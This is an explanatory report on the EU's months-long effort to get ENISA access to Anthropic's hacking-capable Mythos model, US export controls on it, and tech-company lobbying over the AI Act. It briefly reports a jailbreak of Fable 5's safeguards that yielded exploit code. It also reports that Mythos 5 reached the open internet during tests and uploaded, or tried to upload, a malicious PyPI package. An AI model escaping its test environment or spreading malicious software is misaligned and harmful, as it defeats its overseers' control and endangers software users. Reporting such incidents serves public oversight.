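EU officials spent about five months trying to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release to the public. During the talks, the US government cut off every foreign user's access by letter. In September 2026, Anthropic let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, test one version of the model. ENISA got this access through negotiation, and the Commission has not announced any use of its new power to demand access.

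### Who had the model in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

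Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were all American, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because criminals could also use such a model to find software flaws. In June, it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

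The first group given access to Mythos included no EU-based bodies, Semafor reported. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic and had learned something about how the model worked, but could not test it, according to The Decoder. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but did not say whether it had access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

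### Why ENISA wanted it

ENISA advises the EU and its governments on cybersecurity, assesses how well prepared they are, and runs a public database of software vulnerabilities. Since 11 September it has also run the platform on which manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It does not regulate AI, and it cannot fine a developer or order changes to a model.

The AI Office needs to know whether a developer has controlled its model's risks, while ENISA needs to know how quickly such a model finds software flaws, because hospitals, banks and power companies then have to fix them at least as quickly.

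Many organisations patch their systems far too slowly. In an ENISA survey of companies that manage IT systems for others, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Frontier AI is expected to cut the time needed to find a flaw from days to hours. ENISA is still evaluating AI's effect, so it has not yet included AI in its official threat rating.

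### The missed hearing and OpenAI's offer

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and asked that ENISA get access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice.

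LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the officials who did attend were fairly calm. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said her staff had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained access. Her main concern was that other models would soon have the same abilities and strain Europe's defences. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not expect a security "doomsday", because companies were already using less sophisticated models to fix their own flaws. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the debate was about much more than Mythos and that governments must not forget the basics. Six of the 27 member states had still not put NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, into national law.

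The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said more bluntly that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it.

On 11 May, Politico reported that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's talks with governments, had offered the Commission access to a new OpenAI model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI was also contacting member states. Osborne said the aim was to help Europe defend its institutions, utilities and infrastructure. The offer was also good for OpenAI's business, because it made the company look helpful in the same week that people were criticising its main rival, Anthropic, for staying away.

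### The San Francisco talks

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to learn more about Mythos and ask for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body to do so.

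On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The Free Press Journal reported that the new countries included France and Germany, so some European companies were due to get access to Mythos when no EU authority had it yet. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

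In June, ENISA had only an offer of access to Mythos, although some commentators, including CEPS, wrote as if it already had the model. Anthropic and ENISA still had to agree on "secure access" at the European end, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Anthropic had good reason to insist on this, since a hacker who got into ENISA's account could have used Mythos for attacks.

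The talks also covered how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. If a model runs on servers outside ENISA's control, the agency has to send it the code it wants checked, which could reveal unpatched flaws in European infrastructure to an American company. Anthropic keeps the data of customers using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, for 30 days to detect misuse, but what it agreed with ENISA is not publicly known.

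### Washington cuts off foreign users

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for the general public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, with fewer safeguards. Both were built on the same underlying model.

Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either product, whether inside or outside the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

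The American government restricted access to Mythos 5 through export controls. Under American law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. While the controls were in force, ENISA could not lawfully have used Mythos 5 without American permission. According to the letter that later ended the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, exports would no longer need a licence.

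#### The security claim

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A complete bypass could have given anyone the hacking skills that Anthropic reserved for Mythos users. The US government feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies might misuse such models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

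Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, partly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the government had a weaker case for restricting Mythos 5 than for restricting Fable 5. The main protection for Mythos 5 was that only vetted organisations could use it, and a way around Fable's safeguards did not change that.

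#### How access came back

American users regained access first. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June for "certain trusted partners". These were US organisations. The department lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

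In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 after the formal ban ended, because Anthropic was coordinating their access with the US government. This complicated ENISA's negotiations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

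Some European lawmakers described the US's power to shut off a model as a "kill switch". CEPS argued that the EU was "queuing" for access to a model that threatened its own infrastructure, and that the US could block that access overnight. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that these tools help defenders only if access is reliable.

The US government also gets to test new models earlier. Under a voluntary scheme that President Trump set up in June, developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Anthropic has promised US agencies early access, computing power and staff to help with their tests. The Code of Practice does not entitle the AI Office to early access.

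### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The company declined to comment.

ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September with better cyber and biology capabilities, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

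| Version | Released | Intended users | European authorities known to have tested it by mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners | UK institute |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | General public | UK institute |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Vetted organisations | ENISA |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Vetted organisations | None |

The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. The Next Web reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while BDM reports only an attempt. ENISA had good reason to test the model itself whichever report is correct.

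It is unclear how much freedom ENISA has in its tests, for example whether it can switch off the remaining safeguards. If it found a serious problem, any order would have to come from the Commission.

#### Was OpenAI really faster?

ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Access to Mythos took five months from the model's announcement, or a little over three from Anthropic's offer. This contrast, which The Next Web treats as important, is partly misleading because OpenAI and ENISA probably had terms in place when Astra came out. ENISA had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). It would be fairer to compare the Mythos timeline with the time OpenAI and ENISA needed to reach their first agreement, but that is not publicly known.

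Still, OpenAI had approached the Commission on its own initiative, while Anthropic made its offer only after weeks of pressure. EU bodies that rely on voluntary access will get it sooner from some companies than others.

### Did the AI Act make a difference?

The Commission has the power to test models under Article 92 of the AI Act, but it has not announced any evaluation of Mythos. The Next Web and BDM link ENISA's tests to Article 55, which only sets out developers' duties. ENISA's access therefore appears to rest on Anthropic's consent.

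The threat of legal action may still have helped. The Commission had warned in May that it could demand access from August, and the agreement came less than six weeks after its powers began. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before they began, and the terms of access and the American restrictions caused the later delay. The Commission has not said whether its new powers mattered. They probably strengthened its position, but no public evidence shows that they changed the outcome.

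If the talks had failed, the Commission would have had a good legal case for testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model, worldwide since 1 July. Because the Commission counts versions from one training run as the same model, it could have argued that Mythos 5 was already on the EU market and that its evaluators needed access without Fable's safeguards. The same argument could work for Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic sells a product in Europe that comes from the same training run.

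A legal right to test would not have worked in the spring, when officials knew least about the danger, because the Commission had no enforcement powers and Anthropic had not yet released Fable 5. It also would not have removed the need for an American licence in June.

### How long an agreement stays useful

Newer models soon overtook Mythos Preview, which had first alarmed EU officials. In December the UK's institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were far better than Mythos Preview at finding ways to attack a network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. In every completed run, both models solved the institute's hardest simulation, a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the result does not prove that the models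 could evade a skilled security team. But a regulator that needs five months to negotiate access to each model will often test an outdated one.

On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and the company's future models. Existing Glasswing members move to the level called Specialized Access. If ENISA counts as a member, it should now receive new versions without another round of talks, unless the US government objects. It is not publicly known whether ENISA has received Mythos 5.1 this way.

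## How do companies lobby over the rules, and what have they won?

Technology companies lobby EU officials directly, through trade associations and through national governments. Their main success on the AI Act is the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. Some companies also asked for a delay to GPAI developers' duties, but they did not get one. Public records show who met whom and roughly how much companies spend, but seldom whether a meeting changed anything.

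### What lobbyists must disclose

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which organisations that try to influence EU policy describe their aims, staff and budgets. *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026) counted 17,269 entries in April 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47% of them and NGOs 27%.

Registration is voluntary, but an unregistered company cannot meet a commissioner. Since January 2025, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has applied the same rule to every Commission manager down to head of unit. The manager must publish the date, subject and minutes of each meeting within two weeks. Euronews (2025) reported that this raised the number of officials who disclose their meetings from 400 to about 1,500. In the AI Office, the rule covers the director and the heads of the six units, but not the engineers and lawyers who work for them.

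Some contacts need not appear in the records even when a manager takes part:

- chance meetings, and purely private or social ones;
- meetings at which lawyers help a client comply with existing law;
- meetings at which a company answers a specific request for facts, data or expertise;
- meetings with foreign governments, so American diplomats can raise a company's concerns without a published record.

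The exemption for expertise matters most for AI because officials often need to ask developers how their models work. A company that explains a test at the Commission's request can easily add its opinion of the rule behind the test.

The minutes also leave out the names of the company's representatives. The European Ombudsman has told the Commission to resume asking lobbyists whether they agree to be named.

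Members of the European Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists, but they may meet lobbyists who are not registered. Many members describe a meeting only as an "exchange of views", according to The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting*. National governments disclose even less at EU level. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that their ambassadors in Brussels had promised to meet only registered lobbyists while their country chairs the Council and during the six months before. Google and Microsoft lobbied national governments while experts were drafting the Code of Practice.

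Journalists and campaigners can learn more by requesting documents. In 2023 TIME used documents it had requested to show that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for regulation. Practice Source's *Time Magazine Exclusive* quotes the opening of TIME's report.

The Register's staff cannot fine anyone, because the Register is based on an agreement between the institutions rather than a law. They can remove a lobbyist and refuse a new registration for up to two years. From 2019 to 2022 they removed an average of 990 registrants a year, nearly all for failing a routine check or not updating their entry. Only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation. In Germany, by contrast, a lobbyist who deliberately breaks the registration rules can be fined up to €50,000.

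#### Changing sides

The EU restricts what people do after leaving its institutions. Former officials must report new jobs to their old institution for two years. Former senior officials may not, in principle, lobby their old colleagues for a year on matters they handled. Former commissioners have to wait two years, and a former president three. Former members of the European Parliament must wait six months before lobbying it.

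There is no such waiting period for a lobbyist who enters politics. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, used to be Meta's head of EU affairs in Brussels. She now helps steer the other half of the Commission's digital package, which would change data-protection law. *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) reports that seven watchdog groups argued in February 2026 that she should have declared a possible conflict of interest. Salla replied that she had followed Parliament's rules, had sold her Meta shares in 2023 and had no remaining ties to the company. A declaration would have led to an open discussion and a committee vote on her appointment.

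### What the companies spend

LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint study with Corporate Europe Observatory, uses the Register's entries on 11 May 2026. These companies declared the largest technology budgets in it:

| Company | Declared yearly spending on EU lobbying | Increase since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least €10 million | €5.75 million |
| Amazon | €9 million | €7.25 million |
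| Apple | €8 million | €6 million |
| Microsoft | €7 million | €2 million |

Google raised its declared lobbying budget by €1 million in the year to May 2026. The 23 largest technology lobbyists together declared €73 million, almost half of the €151 million attributed to the whole digital industry in October 2025. TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025) put the number of registered industry groups at 733 that month. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, and 437 of them held passes to Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

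Two trade associations matter most for AI. CCIA Europe represents large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google. DIGITALEUROPE shares many of those members. It was among the ten biggest lobbying spenders in the digital sector and had increased its budget by €1.2 million, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. A company that belongs to both can make the same argument to an official directly and through each association.

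These studies concentrate on the biggest spenders and cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral much less. In the German parliament's separate Lobbyregister, OpenAI declared lobbying spending of between €180,001 and €190,000 for 2025 and the equivalent of a quarter of one full-time lobbyist, although it named six people who lobby for it. Lobbying spending is higher in the United States, where Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

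#### Meetings

In the first half of 2025, large technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament, together about three per working day. Amazon met Commission officials most often, Meta met the most members of Parliament, and AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

Between Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 and the spring of 2026, Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft held 458 meetings with 206 members of Parliament. The US mission to the EU held 46. Mistral met at least three commissioners or their advisers in 2025, judging by Pouré's access request to the Commission (*Meetings with Mistral AI*).

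#### How reliable are the figures?

The spending figures are good enough to rank the largest companies, but not to distinguish between companies that spend similar amounts. Companies declare their own budgets in bands, and the league table uses the bottom of each band. Companies also update their entries at different times of the year.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl suspect that many companies declare too little, but the errors found so far are mostly overstatements. After the two groups complained in 2025, corrections to the Register came to €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that was spending that registrants had omitted, and the rest came from overstated budgets and deleted entries. Many of the implausibly high figures belong to obscure organisations with no Brussels office, 16 of which are excluded from the 2026 league. The corrections are therefore little evidence of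 whether Meta's or Microsoft's figure is right.

Since September 2021, campaign groups and think tanks have had to declare their total budget and main funders but not their lobbying budget, so the Register alone cannot be used to compare their lobbying spending with that of companies.

### How they lobby

A company that wants regular contact with officials needs its own policy staff. OpenAI announced a Brussels office in October 2024. According to The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025), the company's European staff also discussed with the Irish government how Ireland would enforce the AI Act, first over dinner at an industry event in Galway that September and then at a formal meeting in October.

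Some companies recruit people who have worked in government. Fortune (2025) reported that when Mistral launched in 2023, Cédric O, a former minister under Emmanuel Macron, became an adviser and major shareholder. O may have helped turn the French government against binding rules for foundation models that November, but the government also had its own reasons to protect a promising French company.

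Partnerships give governments and local companies a stake in a developer's success. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany", a plan to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through an SAP subsidiary. OpenAI has also lobbied for a German AI institute and offered its experience from other countries. In December 2025 the AI Act was the only project listed in OpenAI's entry in the lobby register, Bundestag (2025), but by August 2026 the entry also listed the institute. An institute like Britain's could not fine OpenAI, so the company had commercial as well as safety reasons to want one.

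Companies can use open letters to make their own demands look widely shared across Europe. In September 2024 Meta organised a letter called "EU needs AI", written in the name of European business. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it.

Technology companies also pay for policy research. In April 2025 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank they help to fund, urged the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws". *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, accepts that such organisations may believe what they write, but argues that companies choose to fund them because their work will mostly support the companies' positions. This fits Blum's view that funders rarely dictate results, because they don't need to if they pick the right institute.

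European allies can be more persuasive than any of this, especially for a young company. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, took a significant stake in Mistral as part of a €1.7 billion funding round, according to Tech.eu. The deal gave Mistral the backing of one of Europe's most important technology companies.

### Mistral's advantage as the home developer

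Mistral can present its own commercial interests as Europe's. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, introduces a company policy paper with a warning about Europe's reliance on "foreign dominance". *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Mistral presented a 22-point plan in Brussels in spring 2026 for speeding up AI development in Europe. It also quotes Charles Thibout, a political scientist in Strasbourg, who points to Mensch's close ties with Macron.

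On competition policy, OpenAI has more in common with Mistral than with Google. American developers cannot easily ask for protection from foreign companies, so OpenAI talks about company size instead. It told the Commission in September 2025 that it struggled to compete with "entrenched companies", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets*. Mistral's Mensch made a similar case when he met the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, on 24 February 2026. Comte and Crofts reported for MLex that he spoke about competing with "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

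The companies also turn to different governments. Joel Kaplan of Meta said in February 2025 that the company would ask Trump for help whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it. Mistral can appeal to the French president.

Being European gives Mistral no exemption from the AI Act, and fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on a company its size than on Google. In July 2025 it joined other companies in asking for a pause in the AI Act, but it also agreed to sign the Code of Practice. Refusing to sign, as Meta did, would almost certainly have weakened Mistral's claim to be Europe's trustworthy alternative.

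### The AI Omnibus as a test of influence

The campaign to pause the AI Act grew after September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote in a report for the Commission that it was one of the laws holding back European companies. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the duties for GPAI models, due to begin a month later, as well as those for high-risk systems.

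The Commission refused to pause the rules, and the GPAI duties began on time. Kroet reported that the Commission was still ruling out a pause at the end of October. On 19 November, it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

Industry groups wanted more than a delay. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA Europe welcomed the delay but complained that the Commission had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper of 16 February, also called for a delay but argued that the proposal missed the core issue. The association wanted to reopen more of the Act, partly because makers of machinery and medical devices faced overlapping requirements. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, warned that a rushed law would "freeze unresolved problems for years", according to DIGITALEUROPE (2026).

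These two demands conflicted because companies needed a law passed before 2 August to get their delay, and passing it that quickly left little time for deeper changes. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May.

| What companies or their associations wanted | What the final law did |
|---|---|
| Later high-risk rules | Postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Less overlap with product-safety law | Moved machinery to its own rules; gave medical devices only a delay |
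| No public registration of products that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Kept registration, with less information |
| A 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content | Gave four months, only for systems already on the market |
| A higher computing threshold for systemic risk | Left it at 10^25 FLOP |
| A pause in the GPAI duties | Kept the duties and the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 |

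The main winners were therefore companies that make or use AI for purposes such as hiring and lending. Frontier developers also benefit if they sell such systems or supply the models for them. But their most demanding duties did not change, and the AI Office gained power over the developers' own products.

#### How the two sides judged it

CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called the postponement "the bare minimum", since the technical standards companies need were still missing. The association's AI policy lead, Boniface de Champris, complained of a "glaring gap" between politicians' promises of simpler rules and the result. DIGITALEUROPE's February paper implies a similar judgement, because the final law moved dates much more than it rewrote the Act.

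Associations representing other kinds of companies were happier. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), written for app developers, found that the law addressed several of their concerns about burdens on small companies. EuroCommerce, which represents retailers and wholesalers, called the May deal a positive step, according to EUbusiness.

BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) describes "significant setbacks" for consumers. BEUC mainly objects that people will deal with AI in hiring, credit and insurance for longer before companies have to show that it is safe. It also fears that moving machinery out of the Act's stricter rules will leave gaps. It welcomes the new ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

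#### Did lobbying cause the delay?

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's whole digital package with companies' demands and concluded that it followed the companies' main messages, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* (2026). They also found that 114 of the 138 participants in the Commission's five "reality check" workshops on the package were companies, and only nine were civil society organisations.

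The proposal matches the companies' demands, but that doesn't prove lobbying caused it. The Commission had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk rules, because standards were late and many governments had not set up their authorities. It could have reached the same decision without any lobbying. The American government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules, and von der Leyen had made competitiveness a priority.

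The proposal to end registration is better evidence of industry influence. Companies wanted the change and the Commission proposed it, though Parliament and the Council later removed it. Late standards cannot explain the proposal, since a company does not need a standard to enter a product in a database. The Commission may have only wanted to cut paperwork. Still, companies seem to have had more success while the Commission was drafting than when Parliament and the Council were negotiating.

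Companies have so far failed to get the computing threshold raised, even with support from experts and governments. If the Commission raises it later, the companies' lobbying will again be only one of several possible explanations.

### Expertise and unequal access

The best argument for lobbying is that officials need to know how a rule will work in practice. The EU treaties require the institutions to maintain a dialogue with outside groups, and the Court of Auditors accepts that lobbyists can supply valuable data and expertise. A developer may be the only organisation that knows how long a safety test takes or what a model's logs contain. Without that information, the Commission could write an expensive rule that doesn't protect anyone.

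Critics object that companies get far more access to policymakers than anyone else. Kergueno found that 500 organisations have accounted for 47% of the Commission's recorded meetings with lobbyists since December 2024. Of the 100 with the most access, 84 represented corporate interests. NGOs took part in only 16% of meetings, although they make up 27% of the Register. Margarida Silva of SOMO told AFP that such intense lobbying by the world's richest companies was "a democratic threat".

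Meeting counts are a crude measure, because a half-hour courtesy call counts as much as a detailed negotiation. They also cover every subject, not just AI. But the imbalance matters more in AI than in many other fields, because few outsiders can tell an official when a developer's technical claim is wrong.

LobbyControl wants "firewalls" that would keep technology companies away from some decisions, as the EU already does, imperfectly, with tobacco companies. Firewalls would be hard to apply to AI, because the Commission cannot supervise a model without talking to its developer. The group's other main proposal, a legally binding register with penalties for false entries, would be easier to justify and would still let the Commission talk to developers.
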